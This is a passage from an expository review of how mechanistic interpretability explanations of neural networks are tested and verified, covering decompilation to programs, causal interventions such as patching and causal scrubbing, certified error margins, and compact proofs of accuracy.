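Huang and colleagues explain the six failures on the right by saying that these networks rely on tangled rules of thumb and contain no short program. That is plausible, but a failed search cannot establish it. The five failures among networks that did generalise all involved layer normalisation. One of these networks was perfect at every length on the bracket task with a maximum depth of three, yet the method failed to decompile it, while succeeding on the networks for depths two, four and twelve. Either the depth-three network solves the problem in an unusual way or the method missed a short program, which Huang and colleagues accept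 can happen.

A further test used six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones, and required programs to match the networks only on short inputs. Three of the six became decompilable. So a network can do a task almost perfectly on the inputs being tested and still yield no short program by this method.

The successful translations were fairly stable across training runs. Ten networks were trained to find the most frequent character, each from a different random starting point. They gave seven different pruned diagrams of connections, but all ten gave the same program. None of this has been done with large language models, and Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model has a simple RASP program, though parts of one might.

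### When a program counts as an interpretation

The 90 per cent rule compares outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* that a program should also match the network's intermediate steps, and they propose axioms that make this measurable.

The axioms divide the network and the program into the same number of steps. For each step i, the researcher supplies two translations: αᵢ turns the network's activations into the program's symbols, and γᵢ turns symbols back into activations. Write Nᵢ and Pᵢ for the first i steps of the network N and of the program. Two of the axioms then require, for an input x,

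αᵢ(Nᵢ(x)) = Pᵢ(x)

N(x) = Restᵢ(γᵢ(Pᵢ(x)))

The first axiom requires the program's intermediate results to agree with the network's. The second requires the output to stay the same when the program's first i steps replace the network's and the network's remaining steps (Restᵢ) are then run. Both must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs from a stated distribution, so ε is the permitted error rate. The other two axioms apply the same requirements to each step separately, starting from the network's own activations. Satisfying these two is not enough, because small errors add up. Ten steps that each fail on 1 per cent of inputs could together fail on 10 per cent.

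Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a transformer trained to solve 2-SAT. Solving a 2-SAT problem means deciding whether some choice of true and false for the letters in a formula such as "(A or B) and (B or not C)" makes the whole formula true. Their formulas had ten brackets and up to five letters, and the network was right 99.76 per cent of the time. They concluded that its first layer gathers the contents of each bracket. In the second layer, 34 units check the formula against the 32 possible choices of true and false, and strong activity in any one of them makes the network answer "satisfiable".

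The researchers wrote two versions of the program, which differ in what makes a unit active. In the simpler version, a unit is active if any of a certain set of choices makes the formula true. The other version allows more complicated conditions, because they had noticed that some choices make a unit less active.

| | Simpler program | More complicated program |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer differs from the network's | 0.29% | 1.28% |
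| Pattern of active units differs from the network's | 30.9% | 18.2% |

(These are upper confidence limits on the error rates.) Anyone comparing only the outputs would choose the simpler program, even though it describes what happens inside less accurately. The axioms therefore require more than equal outputs, but they don't specify how much disagreement is too much. The better program still gets at least one of the 34 units wrong on nearly a fifth of formulas, and Palumbo and colleagues set no limit beyond which it would no longer count as an interpretation.

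By this standard, the 2026 pipelines have shown less than their output scores might suggest. In Huang and colleagues' unpruned program, the variables determine the network's activations at every layer, so the proof also covers agreement on the intermediate steps. After pruning, the program is tested on its outputs. Zhang and colleagues fit each formula to its own component, which resembles the axiom for separate steps, but then score the assembled program on the task. The 49,189 matches for the Breakout network are only between moves, and the evidence about its internal workings is the decompilers' agreement with Astra's own description.

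Whether an account satisfies the axioms also depends heavily on the translations, which the researcher chooses. Palumbo and colleagues tested a published account of a network that does modular addition, the clock-face arithmetic mentioned earlier. The account matched the network perfectly when they treated intermediate results as the same if everything downstream was affected in the same way. When they instead rounded the results to one decimal place, the second step never matched. They acknowledge that ignoring differences that have no effect, though reasonable, brings the test of the intermediate steps closer to another test of outputs.

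The two absolute-value networks show that translating between a network's values and a program's can hide a difference in how they compute. The program that adds σ(x) and σ(−x) can be tested on the other network, which computes 2σ(x) − x. After its first step, that network holds σ(x) and x. Since σ(−x) = σ(x) − x, one subtraction turns these into the program's two values, and another turns them back. The program therefore passes all four axioms without error, although the network has no unit for σ(−x). But setting σ(x) to zero in both makes the program's output differ from the network's, as in the earlier example.

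The verdict is defensible, since both hold the same information at each step and differ only in how they represent it. That may be all a researcher wants to know, but it is not enough for someone who needs to predict what removing a unit will do. More complex translations are worse, because they can do part of the computation themselves and make a poor program look right.

Palumbo and colleagues also describe a stricter axiom, which requires that a compiler can turn the program back into a network with the same structure and weights as the original. A straightforward compiler would turn the program for σ(x) + σ(−x) into a network with two units, so the one-unit network would fail this test. They consider the axiom hard to meet in practice, did not apply it to either of their networks, and leave it as a goal for future work.

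## The case for treating an explanation as a hypothesis to test

Huang and colleagues took every line of their candidate programs from the weights, but they decided by experiment which lines to keep. Many researchers think experiments must settle whether an explanation is right. Nobody has a maker's knowledge of a trained network, so even someone who has studied the weights can only conjecture what they do together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare interpretability researchers to physicists studying the weather, who did not design the system but want to explain it well enough to predict it and perhaps steer it. On this view, an explanation deserves belief only if it has led to correct predictions that could have turned out wrong.

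Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is about the network itself, refers to things that really exist in the network, traces an unbroken chain of causes, and is falsifiable. The last condition comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. They say an explanation must yield testable predictions, and that tests can refute it but never prove it true.

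### Explanations that nobody tried to refute

The best argument for such a strict rule is what happened when researchers didn't follow it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Morcos and Leavitt, 2020) describes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. If a network labels an image "cat" and the map highlights the ears, people naturally conclude that the network recognised the cat by its ears. Researchers used these maps widely, including on medical images.

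Other researchers then made maps for networks whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Such a network can't recognise anything, so a map of its reasons should look very different. Many of the methods gave nearly the same map as they had for the trained network. Many of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained network. A cat's ears have sharp edges, and people notice edges, so the maps looked right whether or not they reflected the network. In two experiments, seeing the maps gave people little or no help in predicting a network's answers.

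Researchers could have discovered this much earlier by asking what result would count against the maps. Morcos and Leavitt mainly blame the lack of clear, falsifiable hypotheses, but also the appeal of pictures, unchecked assumptions behind the methods, too little measurement, and too few tests of whether explanations help people. They accept intuition as a source of hypotheses. Four years later, *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, still described most studies' evaluations as ad hoc.

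### Removing a part

A hypothesis about a mechanism implies what should happen when researchers change part of that mechanism. In the simplest test, ablation, they remove a part and measure how much the network's loss rises or its accuracy falls. Performance should get worse when they remove a part that the hypothesis names, but not when they remove any other part.

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 article by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the example of a network that does clock-face arithmetic by representing numbers as waves. The researchers who proposed this explanation removed the wave frequencies they thought the network relied on, and its loss rose greatly. Removing other frequencies at random had no effect.

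When a prediction of this kind fails, the reason may be unclear. If removing a part named in the explanation changes nothing, the explanation may be wrong, or another part may do the same job. If removing a part the explanation doesn't name does damage, the explanation may have left something out, or the method of removal may itself have caused the damage.

The second problem depends on what "removing" means. Suppose a unit's value is always close to 5, and the next layer subtracts 5 from it. The unit carries almost no information about the input, yet setting it to zero could badly disrupt the later layers. Researchers can set it to its average value instead, but a unit may never take its average value, as when a unit that is always either −10 or 10 has an average of 0.

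Redwood Research therefore recommends resampling, which means giving the part the value it had on another input chosen at random. The rest of the network then receives a value that the part normally produces, but that is unrelated to the current input. This matches what researchers usually mean when they call a part unimportant, which is that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work without it.

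### Copying a value from another run

Ablation can show that a network needs a part, while activation patching tests whether the information in that part is enough to restore an answer. A common test case is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Patching also requires a corrupted version of the sentence, such as one where Mary gives the drink and the right answer is "John".

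The researcher runs GPT-2 on the original sentence and stores its activations. Then they run it on the corrupted sentence, but with one part, such as a few attention heads, set to its stored values. To measure the effect, let g be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Then

recovery = (g patched − g corrupted) / (g original − g corrupted)

If g is 3 on the original sentence, −1 on the corrupted one and 2 after patching, recovery is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Researchers often cut off recovery values below 0 or above 1.

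Recovery near zero means copying this part alone does not restore the answer. The part may carry no relevant information, or it may work only together with others. Patching tests only what differs between the two sentences. Both call for a person's name, so high recovery does not show how GPT-2 comes to predict a name rather than another kind of word.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) breaks the proposal of a circuit into three claims that can fail separately: the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and the circuit contains nothing superfluous. The researchers tested six published circuits. They could remove 20 per cent of the connections from two of them with little effect on how well those circuits approximated the model.

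### Swapping one step of an algorithm

Patching shows where information is, but a researcher may want to test a whole algorithm. Suppose a network has learned to add three single-digit numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c, and that a certain group of units holds S. Checking the network's sums will not test this hypothesis, because a network that adds b and c first would give the same answers.

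The researcher runs the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), where S should be 9. They then run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but give the chosen units the values they had on the source. This is an interchange intervention. If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 9 and 3 and outputs 12, rather than the base sum of 6 or the source sum of 15.

An output of 12 would be good evidence that the units hold a + b, but one such swap is not enough. Each source number is 3 larger than the matching base number, so the output goes up by 3 for every number whose contribution the units carry. The output would stay at 6 if the network ignored the units and would be 9 if they held only a, but it would also be 12 if they held b + c, because 1 + 11 = 12. A source of (4, 7, 0) separates these two hypotheses, because the output should be 11 + 3 = 14 if the units hold a + b and 1 + 7 = 8 if they hold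 b + c.

It is therefore better to draw many bases and sources at random and count how often the prediction is right. Here are four swaps with invented results:

| Base | Source | S on the source | Predicted output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 7, 0) | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| (8, 1, 5) | (2, 2, 9) | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| (6, 0, 2) | (9, 8, 1) | 17 | 19 | 18 |

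Three of the four predictions are right, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 0.75. By comparison, units that the network ignores would score about 0.07 with random digits, because a + b is the same for the base and the source in about 7 per cent of pairs. Units that held b + c would score no higher. The miss in the last row is also useful, because if the misses mostly involve large sums, the network may handle those sums differently, which gives the researcher a new hypothesis to test.

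Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop the theory behind this test and propose it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The theory treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The researcher supplies two translations. One, τ, turns the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the algorithm, such as "set S to 9", into a change to the network. The algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network if, for every input and every intervention i,

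τ(network's state after ω(i)) = algorithm's state after i

In practice this holds only approximately, and researchers mostly compare the final outputs, as in the table.

The method can compare hypotheses that ordinary testing can't separate. In *Scaling interpretability with LLMs*, Stanford NLP Group researchers gave the language model Alpaca a simple task with an amount of money and two limits. They wrote down four algorithms that each solve it perfectly. For each algorithm, they trained a search procedure to find where Alpaca might hold the intermediate values, then measured interchange intervention accuracy on examples kept out of the search. They needed separate examples because a search over many places can find one that fits by luck.

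A low score refutes only the combined claim that the network implements the algorithm and computes S at the chosen location. The network might implement the algorithm but compute S in other units. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges this limitation of the earlier work, in which researchers had to choose which locations to test and could miss a structure that was there.

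### Making every permitted swap at once

Causal scrubbing takes the idea further by replacing, in the same run, all the activations that a hypothesis about a network implies are interchangeable.

Redwood Research illustrates this idea with a network that receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the two results, while the third number and part C do not matter. If this is right, the network should work just as well on the input (5, 6, 7) when part A's value is replaced with the one it had on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. Part C's value can be replaced with the one it had on any input.

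The full procedure is:

1. Choose a reference input at random, and start from the network's output.
2. For each part that matters according to the hypothesis, choose a random input on which the hypothesis gives that part the same result as on the reference input.
3. Compute the part's value from that input, applying the same procedure to everything that feeds into the part.
4. Give the parts that supposedly do not matter their values from an unrelated random input.
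5. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the loss.

If the hypothesis is right, all this shuffling should leave the loss about the same. The team reports the result as the share of performance recovered:

recovered = 1 − (scrubbed loss − normal loss) / (baseline loss − normal loss)

The baseline is the loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs. A result of 100 per cent means that the test's shuffling did not increase the loss, and 0 per cent means that the network did no better than this baseline.

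The team applied the method to the accepted explanation of induction, a simple skill of language models. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, the model predicts "Dursley". The explanation involved two attention heads in successive layers. The first head marks each word with the word before it. The second looks for a place marked with the current word and copies the word there. In a small two-layer model, on text where induction was likely to help, this explanation recovered only 35 per cent of the performance.

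The researchers revised the explanation to let the second head compare three consecutive word-pieces instead of one, and use more of the first layer's output at the current position. They also gave a special role to three first-layer heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current word. The revised explanation recovered 86 per cent. It kept the outline of the original, but most of the model's performance on this text depended on details the original had left out.

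The team also tested an explanation of how a small transformer decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. According to this explanation, which the researchers had already worked out by other means, two heads check that there are as many opening as closing brackets, and a third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. This recovered 88 per cent. The figure rose to 93 per cent when the researchers added that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket. The first score did not show that this detail was missing.

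Redwood Research then specified how the heads obtain their information. The score fell to 88 per cent with details for only the first two heads, to 84 per cent with details for only the third, and to 72 per cent with details for all three. Redwood concludes that the hypothesis is subtly wrong in several ways.

### How much a score is worth

A hypothesis that claims less permits fewer swaps and so has fewer ways to fail, which means that a score of 93 per cent is not necessarily better than one of 72. The hypothesis that everything in the network matters permits no swap that could lower the score, so it recovers 100 per cent and explains nothing. Popper's point about daring predictions applies here, since a detailed explanation with a lower score may be worth more than a vague one with a higher score.

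The scale can also make an explanation look better than it is. The bracket network has a normal loss of 0.0003 and the baseline is 4.30. Scrubbing the network's activations under the most detailed hypothesis gives a loss of 1.22, hence the score of 72 per cent. But about 26 per cent of the strings are balanced, so always giving a 26 per cent probability of "balanced" would produce a loss of only 0.57, which is better than the scrubbed network. This does not make the explanation worthless, because the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, but "72 per cent explained" would be a very generous summary.

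Revising a hypothesis until its score improves carries a further risk. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow from the physicist David Deutsch the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. They express it with the quantity

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase this quantity. The person who explained the adding network could always write "except when S is 17" after seeing the last row of the table. Each such exception buys some accuracy at the price of complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value success on data that nobody had when they made the explanation. By that standard, a revised explanation of induction that passed on a new kind of text would be better supported than one that merely rose from 35 to 86 per cent.

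Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote *Causal Scrubbing*, later said its main contribution was negative results, which helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability a few months afterwards. He thinks no one has produced a very faithful explanation of what happens inside a non-toy network, and he suspects that few people adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that the explanation of clock-face arithmetic had held up quite well when he tested it with causal scrubbing himself.

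Supporters of testing can welcome such failures, because a test that every explanation passed would be useless. But the failures are a setback for anyone who hoped to base a safety claim on an explanation of a large model. Even passing a test would not prove an explanation correct, since a wrong one can pass if, for example, two properties always occur together in the test data.

### Error bounds that allow for looking

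Each of these scores is an average over a sample of tests, and researchers often report it without a margin of error. They also check results as they arrive, stop when they have seen enough, and look for more cases like the ones that failed. These practices are sensible, but the usual formulas for margins of error assume that researchers don't use them. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides margins that remain valid when they do.

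The researcher must first declare a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions, and a rule for scoring each test from 0 to 1. For the adding network, the inputs could be all triples of digits with equal probability. The intervention could insert S from another random triple, and the score could be 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The researcher then estimates the average score over the two distributions.

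If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, a standard result gives

margin = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where δ is the accepted chance of error. Suppose 940 of 1,000 swaps come out as predicted and δ is 0.05. The margin is 0.043, so the true score is between 0.897 and 0.983 with 95 per cent confidence.

That holds for a single check at the end, but someone who checks after every swap has many chances to stop during a lucky streak. Asiaee therefore divides the 5 per cent (δ) among all possible stopping points, giving the nth a share of 6δ/(π²n²). This lets the researcher check as often as they like and stop at any point, but after 1,000 swaps it widens the margin to 0.095 and reduces the lower limit from 0.897 to 0.845.

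A second method recovers most of this loss. The researcher imagines a gambler for each possible value m of the true score. Each gambler starts with one unit of money and bets before every test on whether the result will be above or below m. If m is the true score, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. So the researcher can rule out every m whose gambler reaches 20 units. When the results vary little, the gamblers betting against wrong values reach 20 units quickly. In Asiaee's experiments, this method needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests to establish the same claim.

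Looking for failures requires another correction, because a sample full of suspected failures makes the explanation seem worse than it is. Asiaee mixes the declared distribution with one that the researcher may change as results come in, and gives each result a weight:

weight = declared probability of the intervention / probability with which it was actually chosen

Suppose the declared distribution selects a certain swap 1 per cent of the time, and the researcher now wants to add draws from a second distribution that selects it half the time. If 70 per cent of draws come from the declared distribution and 30 per cent from the researcher's, the swap comes up with probability 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.157. Each result from that swap then gets a weight of 0.01/0.157, or about 0.06. On average, the weighted score equals the score under the declared distribution.

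The guarantee holds only if the researcher settles how to choose each intervention before seeing its result. Earlier results may influence only the choice of interventions, and the inputs must still be drawn at random from the declared distribution. Someone who tests ten circuits and reports the best one must also widen the margins, for example by allowing each circuit only a tenth of δ.

Asiaee tried the method on circuits for the sentence about Mary and John. Restoring 13 attention heads in GPT-2 gave an average recovery of 0.972, and 102 tests were enough to certify that the true average is at least 0.90. But three of those heads alone gave 0.964 and took 110 tests. Certified high recovery is therefore weak evidence about what the other ten heads contribute.

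Another experiment shows that an explanation's faithfulness score can depend heavily on the declared interventions. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and made a simpler version by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Asiaee then swapped some of these units' values in both networks and checked whether the networks still gave the same answer. When each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, they agreed 99 per cent of the time, and 64 tests certified a score of at least 0.90. At 50 per cent, they agreed only 69 per cent of the time. The networks were the same in both cases, so "99 per cent faithful" means little unless the researcher states which interventions it covers.

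Adapting the tests to earlier failures did not reduce the number needed. To show that a poor explanation scored below 0.70, random sampling needed a median of 88 tests over five runs, and the adaptive procedure needed 118. To certify a good explanation near the threshold, the medians were 1,217 for random sampling and 3,800 for the adaptive procedure. The correction is still useful because it lets researchers investigate failures without spoiling their estimate.

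Asiaee states that the method estimates a score and does not solve the problem of identification. An explanation could score 0.97 with a narrow margin and still have the wrong causal structure. The score is also an average, so the 13 heads could restore nothing on one sentence in fifty and still reach 0.97. The certificate no longer applies once the sentences come from a different distribution. Ruling out such failures for every input in a set would require a proof.

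## The case for proving guarantees from the weights

Because a trained network's exact weights are available, people can try to deduce how often the network is right over a whole set of inputs instead of estimating it from a sample. If they succeed, the claim has no margin of error and covers inputs that nobody has tried.

Computer scientists already prove some properties of networks, but mostly local ones, for example that no tiny change to a particular photograph will alter the label the network gives it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove bounds on accuracy over all possible inputs. They asked whether understanding the network's mechanism could make such a proof take much less computation than running the network on every input.

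### How a compact proof works

A compact proof combines a computation with a theorem. The computation, C, takes a network's weights and returns a number. The theorem, which people prove once by ordinary mathematics, is that for any weights w that fit the architecture,

C(w) ≤ accuracy of the network with weights w

Running C on a particular network gives a number b, and the theorem guarantees that the network's true accuracy is at least b. The record of the run is part of the proof and is far longer than the theorem, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the run.

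Researchers use their explanation of the mechanism to design C, and a mistaken explanation can make the guarantee useless but not false. For example, if they believe that some part of the network barely matters, they can write C to skip computing the part's effect on each input and instead subtract the most damage the part could ever do. If they are wrong and the part matters a great deal, C subtracts a large amount, so b is low but still a valid bound.

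This resembles ablation, except that the part gets whatever value would hurt the network most. Gross and colleagues call it a pessimal ablation.

Two proofs of a lower bound on a model's accuracy are trivial. Always returning 0 takes almost no compute and is never wrong, while running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most compute. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a bound close to the exact accuracy with little compute.

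### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on Max-of-K, the task of reading K numbers and returning the largest. With v possible numbers, checking every input takes v^K runs, so each extra position multiplies the work by v. In the main experiment, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs, few enough to check them all and compare the results with the proven guarantees. The researchers trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

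The researchers concluded from the weights that the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The hardest input with 50 as its largest number is therefore something like 49, 50, 49, 49, and even there 50 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53 per cent, of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does a direct path by which the last number can affect the output without going through the head.

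The main shortcut relies on the head's output being a weighted average. In the input 5, 9, 50, 20, the numbers 5 and 9 are distractors, while 20 has a special role because the network gives its answer at the last position. Gross and colleagues prove that the network is right on this input if it is right on all the simpler sequences that still have 50 as the largest number and 20 at the end, but contain at most one of the two distractors. Roughly, a mixture of distractors cannot do more harm than the worst of them alone.

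C therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. There are at most v³ ways to choose those numbers, however long the sequence is. C also assumes the worst possible order and computes shared quantities only once. It guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent and takes about 34 million operations, while checking every input takes about four million times as many.

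The difference in computation grows with K. For 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. The shorter proof takes less than two minutes and still guarantees 88.4 per cent.

To run in less than v³ time, C can't check every combination of three numbers, so it has to bound parts of the calculation separately. The resulting bound can be far below the true minimum. Suppose the network's margin in favour of the right answer is the sum of two parts, which are 10 and −8 on some inputs and 3 and 1 on the others. The margin is always 2 or 4, so the network is always right. But the lowest values of the two parts are 3 and −8, which add up to −5, so C can't guarantee that any of the network's answers are right.

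One remedy is to calculate the second part's average for each kind of input and move it into the first part before looking for the minimum. In the example, the first part becomes 2 or 4, nothing remains in the second, and the bound is 2 again. On the real networks, this raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

The table shows some of the 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, with operation counts rounded to the nearest power of two and guarantees averaged over the 151 networks.

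| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Bound parts separately, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Bound parts separately, with the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also reduce the attention scores to their main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Also bound what that pattern leaves out without full matrix multiplication | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

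At this size, the last two strategies give weaker guarantees and save no computation, but the computation they need grows more slowly as networks and vocabularies get larger.

### Small errors with no known structure

The weak guarantees in the lower rows are due to a problem that Gross and colleagues consider the main obstacle to the approach. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. In the product, one pattern (larger numbers score higher) is about 620 times as strong as the next, so reducing the product to that pattern loses little. But computing the product takes many operations, so a shorter proof would have to simplify each matrix before multiplying.

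Each simplification leaves a small remainder with no visible pattern. The researchers don't know how these remainders combine, so C has to bound the error as if they combined in the most damaging way. When Gross and colleagues tried this, their bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

For example, a hundred errors of size 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1, because most of them cancel. Unless someone can prove that they cancel, the bound has to be 10.

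Gross and colleagues call these structureless errors. They suspect there is often no short, humanly understandable reason why such errors stay small. Yet they also propose compact proofs as a measure of how well people understand a network, and say that the difficulties with proofs are really difficulties in understanding. These two views can't both be entirely right, because if the noise in a network cancels for no particular reason, researchers could understand the network fully and still have no short proof.

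### Proofs from a learned dictionary of features

Each of these proofs also required experts to study one small architecture by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this work with a crosscoder, which learns a single list of features to describe the activations at many layers of a network. Only a few features are active on any input. Each feature makes a fixed contribution to each layer, and the sum of these contributions approximates the layer's activations.

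The proof follows the approximation through the network. Let εᵢ be a bound on the distance between the real activations at layer i and the crosscoder's version of them. Then

εᵢ = Kᵢ · εᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ

where Kᵢ is the most that layer i can magnify a difference in its input, and tᵢ is the new error that arises at that layer. The bound at the final layer limits how far the network's loss can exceed the crosscoder's. Unfortunately it can grow very quickly. If K were 3 at every layer, an error of 0.01 would become about 590 after ten layers, even with no new errors.

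Much of the new error comes from features interacting inside the MLPs. A unit applies σ to the sum of the features' contributions, which is not the same as applying σ to each contribution and adding the results. For example, σ(3 − 2) is 1, but σ(3) + σ(−2) is 3. The proof therefore treats each unit as if only its strongest feature were present and counts the others as error.

In ordinary crosscoders for a small language model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for about 30 per cent of the total size of the contributions to a unit. Penalising interactions while training the crosscoder raised this share to 60 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy in the reconstructed activations. In one layer, when the researchers removed all but the strongest feature at each unit, a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty kept 63 per cent of its performance, compared with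 10 per cent for an ordinary one.

Even so, the method gives a meaningful bound only within a single MLP layer. For the whole model, the errors are so large that the proof guarantees nothing, and the researchers present their measure of interaction as the main result, not the proof.

### Estimates that give up certainty

Worst-case errors ruin the bounds, so Gross and colleagues suggest estimating what typically happens instead. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their study, now works on such estimates. It has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification.

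The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the case for analysing the weights with a hypothetical catastrophe that requires three conditions at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ tests.

If the three conditions always occur together, the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times higher than if they are independent. A mistaken explanation can therefore make a dangerous system look safe in this kind of estimate, whereas in a compact proof it lowers the bound.

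The center's researchers reply that when such an assumption fails, there must be a structural reason, and a better explanation would include it. Their methods also may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, the existing explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the network returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. Under the center's rule, the estimate is 100/2ⁿ until someone gives a reason to expect 1 from the other inputs too.

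These explanations only need to be usable by an algorithm, so they could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. In the first version of the proposal, an "explanation" could simply be the right answer. To prevent this, the center now requires one explanation to support good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports the center's strongest result so far. For a single unit whose input x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a formula gives the average of σ(x) exactly, as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 1,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.02.

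For a whole network, Wu and colleagues summarize the distribution of activations at each layer by its averages, variances, covariances, and some higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a normal distribution. They calculate each layer's values from those of the layer before. The result is approximate because they leave out the highest orders.

On MLPs with 256 units per layer, their best methods beat random sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four, for the same number of operations. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. (Counting operations also flatters the method, because in the current software minor steps take up most of the running time.)

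The results for rare events matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take. For events with a chance of around one in 570,000, their typical error was under 30 per cent, while that many random samples would almost certainly have missed such an event entirely.

But all these networks were untrained, with random weights. The mathematical guarantee is an average over random weights, so it doesn't cover trained networks. There is some evidence from trained networks. *Low probability estimation*, a talk from October 2025, describes earlier work on transformers with one to four layers, in which methods that used the networks' internals beat simple random sampling. The team then turned to simpler models to develop the theory.

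The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) concedes that its researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of structure that needs explaining. It also describes an obstacle to working from the weights alone. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code except how it behaves. If somebody scrambled a network's weights like this, analysing them would be hopeless. The center therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms, which requires more than a copy of the finished network.

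In *returning to arc* (2026), the center's executive director gives it about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems far beyond human ability make its work obsolete. He thinks good explanations of trained networks very likely exist, but he puts the chance that anyone can find them with reasonable resources at "less than 50-50".

### Proofs that explain and proofs that do not

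We can prove how accurate a network is without learning anything about how it works. For example, we can prove the Max-of-4 network's exact accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million inputs.

Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained. They take the proof's assumptions about the network's structure as given and count the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour. The count is 2³⁰ for the proof that runs the network on every input, because the network produces 64 output values for each of 2²⁴ inputs. It falls to 2¹⁴ for the proof that checks combinations of three numbers, and to between 2¹² and 2¹³ for the shorter proofs.

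A short proof with a good bound is therefore evidence of real regularities in the weights, since C could not have skipped so many cases without them. The bound also depends on how well the explanation fits. Among proofs that reduced the attention scores to one pattern, the guarantees tended to be higher for networks whose scores fitted that pattern better. Other researchers have since used compact proofs to compare rival accounts of how networks perform group operations, a family of algebra tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the method promising because it rewards many of the qualities that make a scientific explanation good.

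However, readers can easily credit a bound to the wrong part of an explanation. The proof that guarantees 95.3 per cent for the Max-of-4 networks uses the weighted average and the fact that order doesn't matter, then checks every combination of three numbers directly. It doesn't use the most memorable claim about these networks, that they attend more to larger numbers. Only the shorter proofs use that claim, and they guarantee about 70 per cent at best. Most of what the researchers said about the mechanism may well be true, but the 95.3 per cent guarantee doesn't depend on it.

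### From the proof to the running system

Computer scientists have debated since the 1970s what a proof can establish about a program. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, explain it to each other and use the result. They said nobody does this for proofs about programs, because those proofs are long and tedious.

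The objection seems to apply fully to a proof containing 34 million arithmetic operations. Defenders of verification answer that a computer can check the tedious steps, so people need to examine only the checking program, which can be short. Compact proofs divide the work similarly, since mathematicians can read the theorem about C and leave the arithmetic to a machine.

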